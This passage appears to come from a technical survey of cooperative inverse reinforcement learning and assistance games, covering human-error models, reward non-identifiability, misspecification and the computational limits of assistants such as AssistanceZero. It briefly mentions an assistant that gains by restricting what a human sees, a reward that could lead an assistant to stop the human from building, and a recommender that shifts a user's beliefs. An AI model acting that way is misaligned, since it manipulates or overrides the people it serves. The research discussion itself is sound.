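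A defender of CIRL could try to accommodate the proposal by reading θ as encoding what the system should do, including the duties of a good assistant. The mathematics allows this, just as it allows any U. But CIRL assumes that the human knows θ and the robot can learn it from her, and Alice can't simply report how her two instructions should be weighed, because she gives a different answer each time. Preferences that merely vary from round to round, as in the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, cause less trouble as long as we judge each round by the human's preference in that round.

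Alice's first instruction also teaches the robot, and its purpose is to make the robot resist the later Alice, whom it will then be working for. The human and the robot were a team because they shared a reward, but the earlier and later Alice don't share one. An optimal joint policy exists for them only after somebody has decided how much each Alice counts. Unlike θ in a CIRL game, that decision isn't something the human already knows and the robot has yet to learn.

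## The assumption that people act rationally

Even a person who knows her goal and keeps it can make mistakes. In the drinks example, the best pair of strategies earns 10 because the woman always takes the tin she means to. If she picks up the wrong one a tenth of the time, the same pair earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9. No robot can make up the difference, because it sees only which tin she took and can't tell whether she meant to take it.

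### Two ways to allow for mistakes

One repair is to look for the best pair among the policies that people can carry out. If C is the set of those policies, the standard becomes

max V(πᴴ, πᴿ), over every πᴿ and every πᴴ in C

The other repair is to fix a model of how she behaves, π̂ᴴ, and look for the robot's best response:

max V(π̂ᴴ, πᴿ), over every πᴿ

Suppose the woman habitually takes down the tin she doesn't want, again with a slip one time in ten. The best robot makes the other drink, and the pair earns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If we treat her habit as fixed, the pair can do no better. Under the constrained standard, they fall 0.8 short of the 8.9 they could earn if she had a different habit but slipped just as often. The constrained standard is therefore still a definition of joint rationality, because it judges both players without penalising them for failing to do the impossible. The fixed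 model, like the hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues, defines only a good robot for a given person.

The constrained standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which policies belong in C. If C contains every policy, the standard is the same as the original definition, and if it contains only what she does now, it is the same as the fixed model. Some limits on human policies come from training, which can change, so somebody has to judge what she could do with practice, or with clearer labels on the tins.

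Most researchers choose the fixed model, since designers control only the robot. But researchers still need to account for the human. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that programs trained against copies of themselves, with no account of human biases, perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks. *AssistanceZero* uses a simple human model, in which the human's action depends only on the current state and θ.

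### Noisy choice

The usual model of human error is Boltzmann-rational choice, which weights each option by exp(β × its value). Suppose a man chooses between two train journeys, one worth 8 to him and the other 6. If β is 0.5, he takes the better one with probability

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e³) = 0.73

and the worse one 27% of the time. If the worse journey were worth only 2, he would take it 5% of the time. At β = 5 he would make the first mistake about once in 22,000 trips.

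Doubling every value changes his choices in the same way as doubling β, so we can't tell from his choices whether he cares a great deal or is merely careful. The model's predictions also depend on how we count the options. If the timetable lists the worse journey twice under different names, his predicted chance of taking the better one falls from 73% to 58%. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* avoids this problem by treating equivalent moves in its block game as a single move. It also leaves out plainly bad moves, such as placing a block far from the others, because they are very unlikely whichever shape the human wants. The paper suggests that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

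A more serious weakness is that the model treats errors as independent noise. Suppose a man would be better off by 2 points if he went to bed, but stays up watching television because he gives too much weight to the next hour. The robot assumes β = 1 and starts with even odds between the truth and the hypothesis that television is better for him by 2 points. Each late night multiplies the odds in favour of television by e², or about 7.4. After five nights the odds are about 22,000 to one, and further late nights make the robot more confident of the wrong answer. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a probit curve instead of a logistic one to model people who sometimes state the wrong preference, but notes that the two curves are very similar in practice.

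Limited memory causes another kind of error. Someone who has forgotten where she left her phone may search several rooms where it has never been. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, treat this as a sensible search based on a faulty memory. In their model, a person's memories decay, she forms beliefs from what remains, and she chooses well given those beliefs. They tested the model without human participants, using a simulated walker that had to remember an object seen in one room of a T-shaped maze and go to the matching arm. Their algorithm could estimate how fast the walker forgot after observing fewer than 100 steps. An assistant could use the estimate to decide whether a reminder is enough or the person needs to be told where to go. However, the algorithm has to be given the maze and the general form of the forgetting in advance.

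The best response to a noisy human can also be to tell her less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) gives an example in which an assistant does best by restricting what a Boltzmann-rational human sees. A simple case shows how. Option A is better than option B by 3 points on half of all days and by 9 on the rest, and β is 1. If the robot tells the human which kind of day it is, she chooses A 95.3% of the time on the first kind and almost always on the second, for an average gain of 5.93 points. If it tells her only that A is better by 6 on average, she chooses A 99.8% of the time and gains 5.99. Withholding the information raises her reward slightly, but it would be wrong to do so if her errors didn't follow the model.

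### What replaces full rationality

In CIRL the human adapts to the robot, and a fixed list of her habits would lose this. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a condition that preserves it, in the course of designing a faster algorithm for CIRL games. Their algorithm considers one robot plan σ at a time. A plan specifies what the robot does now, aᴿ, and how it will respond to each action the human might take. The human knows θ, so for any given plan the algorithm can calculate what each of her actions is worth:

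Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s, aᴴ, aᴿ, s′) · α(s′)

Here s includes θ, and α(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with the part of the plan that follows aᴴ. The 2016 paper assumes that she takes the action with the highest Q. Malik and colleagues require only that her probability of taking each action be a known function of these Q-values. This condition covers a person who always takes the best action, one who is Boltzmann-rational, and one who usually takes the best action but occasionally picks one at random.

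This relaxes the assumption that she chooses perfectly, but she must still evaluate her options correctly. A short-sighted person doesn't meet the condition. Suppose in one situation action A earns 1 point now and 9 later, while B earns 6 now and nothing later. In another, A earns 9 now and 1 later, while B earns nothing now and 6 later. Without discounting, the Q-values are 10 for A and 6 for B in both situations. Someone who looks only at the immediate reward chooses B in the first and A in the second, so no function of the Q-values can describe her choices. The same is true of a person who has forgotten something relevant or who misunderstands how the robot will respond.

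The algorithm finds the robot's half of the optimal joint policy when the human's rule is to take the best action. If she follows any other rule, it finds the best robot policy for that rule. Her behaviour can change with the robot's plan, but her rule is fixed, so the result is still a standard of rationality only for the robot.

Malik and colleagues used a simulated kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes to test how much the robot's model of the human matters. The simulated human was either pedagogic or literal, and either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish.

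| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Differences of a few points are probably chance. With a literal, rational human, a robot that correctly expected such a human made the right dish 70% of the time, against 74% for a robot that expected to be taught, even though the correct expectation should work at least as well as any other. The differences between rows are much larger. A noisy human who taught did about twice as well as one who didn't, whereas telling the robot that its pedagogic human was noisy hardly changed the result.

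They also ran a small pilot in which 12 people each cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. The participants knew which robot expected to be taught. Ten of the 12 preferred the CIRL robot, but its success rate was clearly higher only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Most participants had a technical background and the task lasted two steps, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether people could play their part in a long game.

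### Goals and errors that produce the same behaviour

A designer who gives up the assumption of rationality might hope to learn from data how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that data alone can't do this. The first part of their argument has four steps:

1. A reward function R and a planner p together produce a person's behaviour. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so her policy is p(R), and p contains all her skill and all her biases.
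2. The most that a robot can learn by watching her is the policy itself. We can grant that it knows this perfectly, for every situation.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly that policy.
4. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

For example, a woman who takes down the coffee tin could have any of these combinations:

| Her goal | Her planner |
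|---|---|
| She wants coffee | She does what is best for her goal |
| She wants to avoid coffee | She does what is worst for her goal |
| She wants nothing | She takes down the coffee tin whatever she wants |
| She likes the act of reaching for that tin | She does whatever pleases her at the moment |

This differs from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found in IRL, where watching a rational person in enough different environments would narrow down her goal. More environments don't help here, because a planner that always does the worst thing does so in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, if one of two drinks is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing, a robot that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin, but its expected loss is still 5.

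Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes p and R, and continue:

5. A program that describes p and R needs only two minus signs to describe the opposite goal and the opposite planner, so the two accounts are about equally simple.
6. A few more instructions make the program run p on R, read off the policy, and describe one of the trivial accounts in the last two rows of the table. Those accounts are therefore never much more complex than the simplest account that fits.
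7. A realistic account must also record which parts of her behaviour are errors, so it is probably more complex than the trivial ones.

They support the last step with evidence but do not prove it. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such details for every bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. But even if step 7 is false, step 5 still means that a robot can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether to pursue a person's goal or its opposite.

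The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the true account in a single letter. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This is a mild restriction, since anyone who designed a language to favour the true account would already have to know that account.

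### Assumptions that can separate them

To address this problem, Armstrong and Mindermann propose building a small set of normative assumptions into the robot. These are assumptions that people share but didn't get from observation alone. People must have them, because they constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and their judgements often agree.

The Boltzmann model already assumes something about how a person's choices relate to her values. If she chooses A over B 88% of the time, she may have β = 1 and value A more by 2, or she may have β = −1 and value B more by 2. Requiring β to be positive rules out the second account. CIRL as first defined makes a much stronger assumption of the same kind, that the person is perfectly rational, so the argument that choices alone don't determine values doesn't affect it. The argument applies once the designer drops perfect rationality and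 needs another assumption to replace it.

A designer can instead limit how bad a person's choices may be without saying how she makes them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible total by at most a stated amount, ε. Suppose a woman takes the coffee tin nine times in ten, and the right tin is worth 10. If she wants coffee, she loses 1 point on average, and if she wants tea, she loses 9. With ε = 2 the robot can rule out tea, but with ε = 9 it can't. The demonstrations don't reveal ε, so the designer still has to supply a judgement about how competent people are. (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) also weakens the usual assumption of noisy optimality, for people who are still learning.)

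Psychology could provide more detailed assumptions. Some researchers explain biases as the best use of limited mental resources in the conditions in which people evolved, which would suggest which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. In 2019, Rohin Shah and others tried instead to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. An experimenter can also pay people for a task and observe how they fall short of a known goal, but this works only if they want the money and make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere.

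Evidence other than choices helps in a similar way. If the woman takes down the coffee tin and then says she wanted tea, most listeners conclude that she made a mistake. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, her remark is more behaviour, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she means would also explain it. Brain recordings raise the same difficulty, as in Hadfield-Menell's example of the neuron spikes. The robot still needs an assumption, but "people usually tell the truth about which drink they wanted" is easier to defend than a complete theory of how they choose tins. What people say can also correct a mistaken assumption about their choices.

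The right assumption may differ from case to case. On AXRP, Daniel Filan asks how a robot should interpret a choice that makes no sense to it, since the human may be irrational or may know something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell replies that in some cases the robot can't distinguish these possibilities by observation. Its interpretation then depends on which combinations of goals and strategies it considered likely beforehand.

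### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a small mistake in the model can distort the goal the robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the mistake by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true probability / model's probability) over the person's actual choices. If she chooses A 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.037.

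Hong and colleagues' first result is discouraging. When actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial, they can take any set of demonstrations and construct a person who is as close as they like to the robot's model but whose θ the robot gets badly wrong. In their example, the robot sees the person choose a single setting. If her θ were in one extreme range, she would hugely overvalue settings very close to that one. The band of overvalued settings can be so narrow that it hardly changes her behaviour overall, yet it makes this one choice strong evidence of a θ that the robot would not suspect. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely, because the construction places the oddity exactly at the choice the robot happens to observe.

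Their second result excludes these cases by assuming that choices depend smoothly on θ. If raising the value of chocolate makes someone prefer it to vanilla, for instance, raising it further never makes her switch back. The expected squared error in θ is then at most

(2 / c) × the divergence

where c measures how sharply her choices respond to θ. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.037 allows a squared error of at most 0.073. For particular biases the guarantee can be too loose to help. For a short-sighted person, Hong and colleagues limit the divergence to

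2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ̃ the discount factor the robot assumes and γ* the one she uses. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 50.

The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value, and 30% of moves did not go as intended. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward grew at most linearly with the divergence. Hong and colleagues found the same in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game in which the robot had to infer the landing pad's location.

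Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's model of the player mixed expert play with this imitation, and its inferences became more accurate as the share of imitation grew. But increasing that share reduces all the model's errors together, whereas a real improvement to a model may correct one error and introduce another. Hong and colleagues write that refining the model will steadily improve the inferred reward, but their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the error falls. Within that limit, a model can still predict people better and infer their goals worse, as in Milli and Dragan's example.

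Other researchers study which mistakes a method can tolerate, without assuming that behaviour identifies θ. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a robot that assumes perfect optimality tolerates none, while one that assumes the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the exact conditions. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, so it is harmless if the robot needs only the person's ranking of policies.

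A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proves that a very wide class of models isn't robust to any error in it, however small. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and considers a reward function that adds 950 points for entering a certain room and takes away 1,000 for leaving it at the next step. Discounted by one step, the loss is worth 950, so it cancels the gain and the predicted behaviour doesn't change. If the person's real discount factor is 0.9, the loss is worth only 900, and each visit to the room earns a net 50 points. With numbers a thousand times larger, each visit earns 50,000, and the robot still can't rule out the reward function from her behaviour. The paper also proves a similar result for errors about how the person thinks the world works.

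This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who find that errors of both kinds do limited harm. But they assume the demonstrations determine θ uniquely, which rules out such hidden additions. A designer can get the same protection by limiting the robot to a few plausible reward functions, as long as the true one is among them.

### Biases that reveal more than rational behaviour

If the robot does know how a person goes wrong, her mistakes can help it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated each bias by changing one part of the equation for V*, the optimal value in an MDP. A noisy person doesn't always choose the action with the highest value. An optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person plans only a few steps ahead. In 20 small random problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, a robot watched these people and updated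 its belief about the reward function using a correct model of their bias. After 30 steps, every bias except one based on loss aversion had some strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person.

A person's preferences can be easier to infer when she plans less far ahead. In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge into traffic, and a robot had to work out which of four reward functions she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever her preference for speed. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

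| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability the robot gave to her true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

The last figure is what the robot would have got by guessing. (The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated from the log losses that Chan and colleagues report.)

This doesn't mean that irrational people can beat CIRL's optimal pair. The rational driver in the experiment ignores the robot, like the expert demonstrator in the office-supplies game, but a CIRL player could overtake in the same way if the information were worth the danger. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task. This would make sense only when bad demonstrations do little harm.

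The benefit also depends on a correct model of the person. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its inference could be so poor that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial belief. In one grid, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond her horizon, and the robot concluded that the distant reward wasn't much better. A robot that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

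Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. Inferring it from what people do or say would require assumptions about their biases, and the experiment is supposed to test those assumptions.

### Mistakes in judging the robot's work

People who work with AI assistants often judge proposals instead of demonstrating a task, and they make mistakes in these judgments too. In RLHF, some developers fit a single β to all annotators, and others vary it with the question. If a question tends to trigger a bias, a low β for the whole question also discounts the answers of annotators who avoided the bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore sets β separately for each response.

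Some proposals are simply hard to check. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite of her code because reading it would take all afternoon, even if she would like the result. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the probability that she accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [gain − ρ · g(d)]))

The gain is how much she would prefer the result to what she has now, d is the size of the change, and g converts size into difficulty. The parameter ρ measures how much difficulty deters her, and κ has the same role as β. Suppose κ = 1, ρ = 0.3 and g(d) = d². She accepts a small edit with a gain of 2 and a size of 1 about 85% of the time, and a rewrite with a gain of 4 and a size of 4 only 31% of the time. The edit is therefore the better proposal, because its expected gain is 1.7 and the rewrite's is 1.2. A robot that ignored the difficulty would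 expect her to accept the rewrite 98% of the time and would take her refusal as strong evidence that she disliked it.

The robot can learn from a refusal how much she is able to check. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the single proposal that is most informative about ρ is one she will probably reject. In their illustration, where ρ is 0.5 and the gain equals the size of the change, she would accept a change of size 2 half the time. The most informative change has a size of about 3, and she would accept it about 17% of the time.

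They built a planner that considers how a user's answer to one proposal would improve the next, and tested it on simulated users who wanted to reach the end of one of four branches within five proposals. When proposals were hard to check, their planner succeeded 51.5% of the time. A planner that also learned about the user but considered only the next answer succeeded 21.5% of the time, and one that knew everything about the user succeeded 99% of the time. When proposals were easier to check, planning ahead did not help. The simulated users followed the response model exactly, which real programmers would not do.

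This planner treats the user's difficulty in checking proposals as fixed and finds a good response to it. Applying the constrained standard to the pair also means asking whether she could check more with better tools, such as a display that shows which lines have changed and why. If she could, C is larger than the planner assumes, and the pair is losing reward that a better robot policy alone would not recover.

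## The cost of computing the ideal, and standards for limited machines

Even if the human knows θ, θ doesn't change, and the human always chooses well, finding the best pair of strategies requires an enormous search in all but small games. The coordinator's prescription for the human assigns an action to every value of θ. With 10 possible values and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible prescriptions at each step, and the coordinator must consider each of them in combination with every robot action. Each additional value of θ multiplies the number of prescriptions by five.

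Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. Planning for several players who each see only part of the situation is NEXP-complete, and the running time of general algorithms can grow doubly exponentially, as 2^(2ⁿ) does. Theorem 1 avoids the worst of this complexity by reducing the game to a POMDP, but they warn that the POMDP has many more actions than the game.

### Planning for one θ at a time

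The algorithm that Malik and colleagues designed considers one robot plan at a time, so the coordinator doesn't have to choose the whole prescription at once. Choosing it all at once seems necessary because what the robot learns from an action depends on what the human would have done with a different θ. But once a plan fixes the robot's responses, the human can choose the best action for her own θ and ignore the other values. For each robot plan, the algorithm makes 10 separate choices among 5 actions, which takes 50 evaluations instead of a search through 9,765,625 prescriptions.

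In the drinks example, the robot has four plans, and the woman's best action under each of them earns:

| Robot's plan | If she wants coffee | If she wants tea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the drink in the tin | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Make the other drink | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Always make coffee | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Always make tea | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The robot's belief matters only in the last column, which weights the two tastes by 0.6 and 0.4. In a longer game, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and discards plans that can't be best under any belief. It never discards the optimal pair, because for every plan it keeps the human's best action.

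Malik and colleagues compared this method with the standard one on a cooking game with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same idea also improved an approximate method that samples possible futures. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 samples, the modified method earned an average of 0.63 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.43 without the change.

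The computed strategies include teaching, as in ChefWorld. In one game, a human who wants tomato soup begins with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Both dishes need bread and meat, so preparing either ingredient might leave the robot unsure which dish the human wants. Pairs that followed these strategies always made the right dish. When the human acted as if alone and the robot used IRL, pairs failed up to half the time.

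The number of robot plans is still a problem. If each player has five actions, there are 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 possible plans consisting of one robot action and a response to each possible human action. For plans one step longer, there are 5 × 15,625⁵, or about 5 × 10²¹. The algorithm discards many of these as it runs, but Malik and colleagues found that adding ingredients, which gives both players more actions, slowed it much more than adding recipes did.

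### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

*AssistanceZero* handles far more goals by using a fixed model of how people play instead of searching for the best pair, so it has no human prescriptions to search. In its Minecraft game, the world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, and θ is a complete house. Placing or breaking a block earns a point if it brings the world closer to the finished house and loses a point if it does the opposite. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 goals.

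The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong and the clearest pattern in its experience was that building loses points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks, along with other adjustments, helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this reward changes the game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

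Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and chooses a move in four steps:

1. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates which type of block belongs at each place in the finished house.
2. It also predicts the human's next action, suggests promising moves for the assistant and estimates the reward still to come.
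3. The assistant simulates many sequences of moves, using these predictions for the human's part and averaging the reward over the possible houses.
4. It picks a move that did well in the simulations.

During training, the network also learns from the simulations and from what actually happened. Suppose an empty place has a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of staying empty. Placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the chance of stone were 40%, placing it would be worth −0.2 points, and the assistant would do better to wait until the human's moves revealed more.

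The researchers compared this assistant with two others based on imitation. One predicted what the human would do next and did it for her when confident, like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to copy an expert human assistant, as language models do before RLHF. With a simulated human, the averages were:

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
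|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The experiments didn't include full RLHF, partly because annotators would have had to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order varied, and participants were not told how the assistants differed. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the others.

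The choice of human model mattered. After three minutes, simulated humans who played to maximise reward had finished at least 79% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation of real players with planning, which finished 26% in the same time.

These results show that a robot can help real people by responding well to a reasonable model of them. We don't know how close the human and robot came to the CIRL optimum, because nobody can calculate it for 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The expert's higher rating suggests that the robot could play its part better. The human players could improve too, for example by learning to mark out the corners of a house first, but the training treats their habits as fixed.

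### Why no efficient method can promise more than 63%

AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to come close to the best pair of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their simpler repeated game, and prove that no efficient method can guarantee more. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. As in Malik and colleagues' method, the human's best policy follows from the robot's, so only the 5⁵ = 3,125 robot policies need to be compared. But with 20 actions for each player, there would be 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, robot policies.

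A small example shows why this search has no general short cut. A woman wants one of six foods, all equally likely, and has two buttons for telling her robot which. The robot can bring one of three trays:

- Tray X holds an apple, bread and cheese.
- Tray Y holds dates, eggs and figs.
- Tray Z holds an apple, bread, dates and eggs.

With two buttons, the robot can use only two of the trays, so the best pair of strategies uses the two that hold the most foods between them, X and Y, which hold all six. A robot that first chose the fullest tray, Z, would gain only one more food from either of the others, so it would satisfy her five times in six.

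Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. If the best k trays hold everything she might want, then at every stage one of them adds at least 1/k of what is still missing. Always taking the tray that adds most therefore leaves a missing share of at most

(1 − 1/k)ᵏ

after k choices. This is 25% for two trays and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The guaranteed share of the best possible result therefore falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share for every problem of this kind unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

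Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any maximum coverage problem into an assistance game, as in the tray example. An efficient method that always found a pair with more than 63% of the best pair's reward would therefore exceed Feige's limit. (For learning over many rounds, they assume that RP ≠ NP, which also rules out efficient solutions by certain randomised algorithms.) One round of such a game, with θ drawn at random, is a CIRL game, so the limit applies to CIRL too. Malik and colleagues' method is still subject to it, because the number of robot plans grows exponentially with the number of buttons. But the limit is on guarantees across all games, and many particular games are easy to solve.

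The learning rules that reach 63% don't need a coordinator during play. The human works out a pair of policies that would have suited her past preferences and plays her half. To keep the calculation manageable, she solves a version in which the robot can split its response to an action among several options, then rounds the result to a definite policy. The robot runs a separate learner for each of her actions. When she presses the blue button, only the learner for that button chooses a response and updates on the reward. These learners give weight to what has worked recently, so they can adapt when she changes her plan.

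The total shortfall is then at most the shortfall from her planning plus the reward lost while the robot adapts to each change in her plan. If she changes her plan rarely and the robot adapts quickly, their average shortfall from the 63% mark goes to zero over time.

The robot's rule is practical because the robot needs to know only its own options, the human's action and the reward, although in CIRL it can't see the reward. The human's rule requires a demanding optimisation that few people would carry out, so the theorem is better evidence about pairs of machines than about people and their assistants. Each round also lasts only one step.

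Another condition is that the preferences can't depend on how earlier rounds went. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals, and an adversary chooses each preference after studying past play. The adversary can limit the pair to succeeding in half of the rounds on average, even though the best fixed pair of strategies would have succeeded in at least two thirds. This is a worst case, but assistants can affect what people want next, as with the recommender that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

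### The best program for a given machine

A standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it. The researchers who built AssistanceZero could tell which of their assistants earned more reward without knowing the optimum, and in small games one can calculate how far a human-robot pair falls short of it. The optimum is less helpful as a target for designers. A robot may miss it because its program is poor or because no program could do better on that computer, and the shortfall alone doesn't show which.

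Stuart Russell had worked on this problem for single agents two decades before CIRL. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four properties that AI researchers might aim for:

- Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility. Since calculation takes time, no real agent can do this outside trivial environments.
- Calculative rationality means eventually finding what would have been the best action at the start. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
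- Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of calculation and action. Making that choice also takes calculation, often more than the original problem.
- Bounded optimality means running the best program that the machine can run.

They recommend bounded optimality, because designers control programs, and only through them an agent's calculations and actions. If L_M is the set of programs that can run on machine M, and V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l in the environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

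l_opt = the l in L_M with the highest V(l, M, E)

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, so it can hold at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess. Some program therefore always meets the standard, though Russell and Subramanian do not yet identify the one for chess.

Their main illustration is a machine that reads the address on a letter and must sort it before the next one arrives. In a small example of this kind, the machine has three rules for reaching a decision. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their decisions are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second rule finishes in time only 30% of the time, so running it alone earns 0.21. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule earns

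0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is the best any program can do here. On a machine twice as fast, the slowest rule alone would earn 0.455 and the two-rule program only 0.375. The best program therefore depends on the machine.

Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve with more complex programs. They also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. In the sorting example, a single program can meet this standard for every pattern of deadlines if its machine is four times as fast.

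A joint version would combine their definition with the constrained standard for people, in which C is the set of policies that a person can carry out:

max V(πᴴ, l), over every l in L_M and every πᴴ in C

Anyone applying it would have to specify the machine as well as C, and count the time that both players spend thinking or waiting. They would also have to choose the program and the human's policy together. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) shows why. It considers a person who can either accept an AI system's advice or solve the problem herself, and argues that the most accurate system is not necessarily the best one for the team. Suppose she is right 90% of the time when she works alone. One system is right in 90 cases out of 100 but gives no sign of which, so the team gets 90 right whether she accepts all its advice or none of it. Another is right in only 85, but it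 marks the 30 cases where it is guessing and is always right in the other 70. If she solves the marked cases herself, the team gets 70 + 27 = 97 right.

The human's best policy also depends on the robot's limits. If the robot can store only two brightness settings for the lamp, the human gains nothing from a code with sixteen messages. Limits can matter even more when the players' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other. If the game is repeated for a fixed number of rounds, betrayal is the only equilibrium strategy for players with unlimited reasoning. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines with limited memory.

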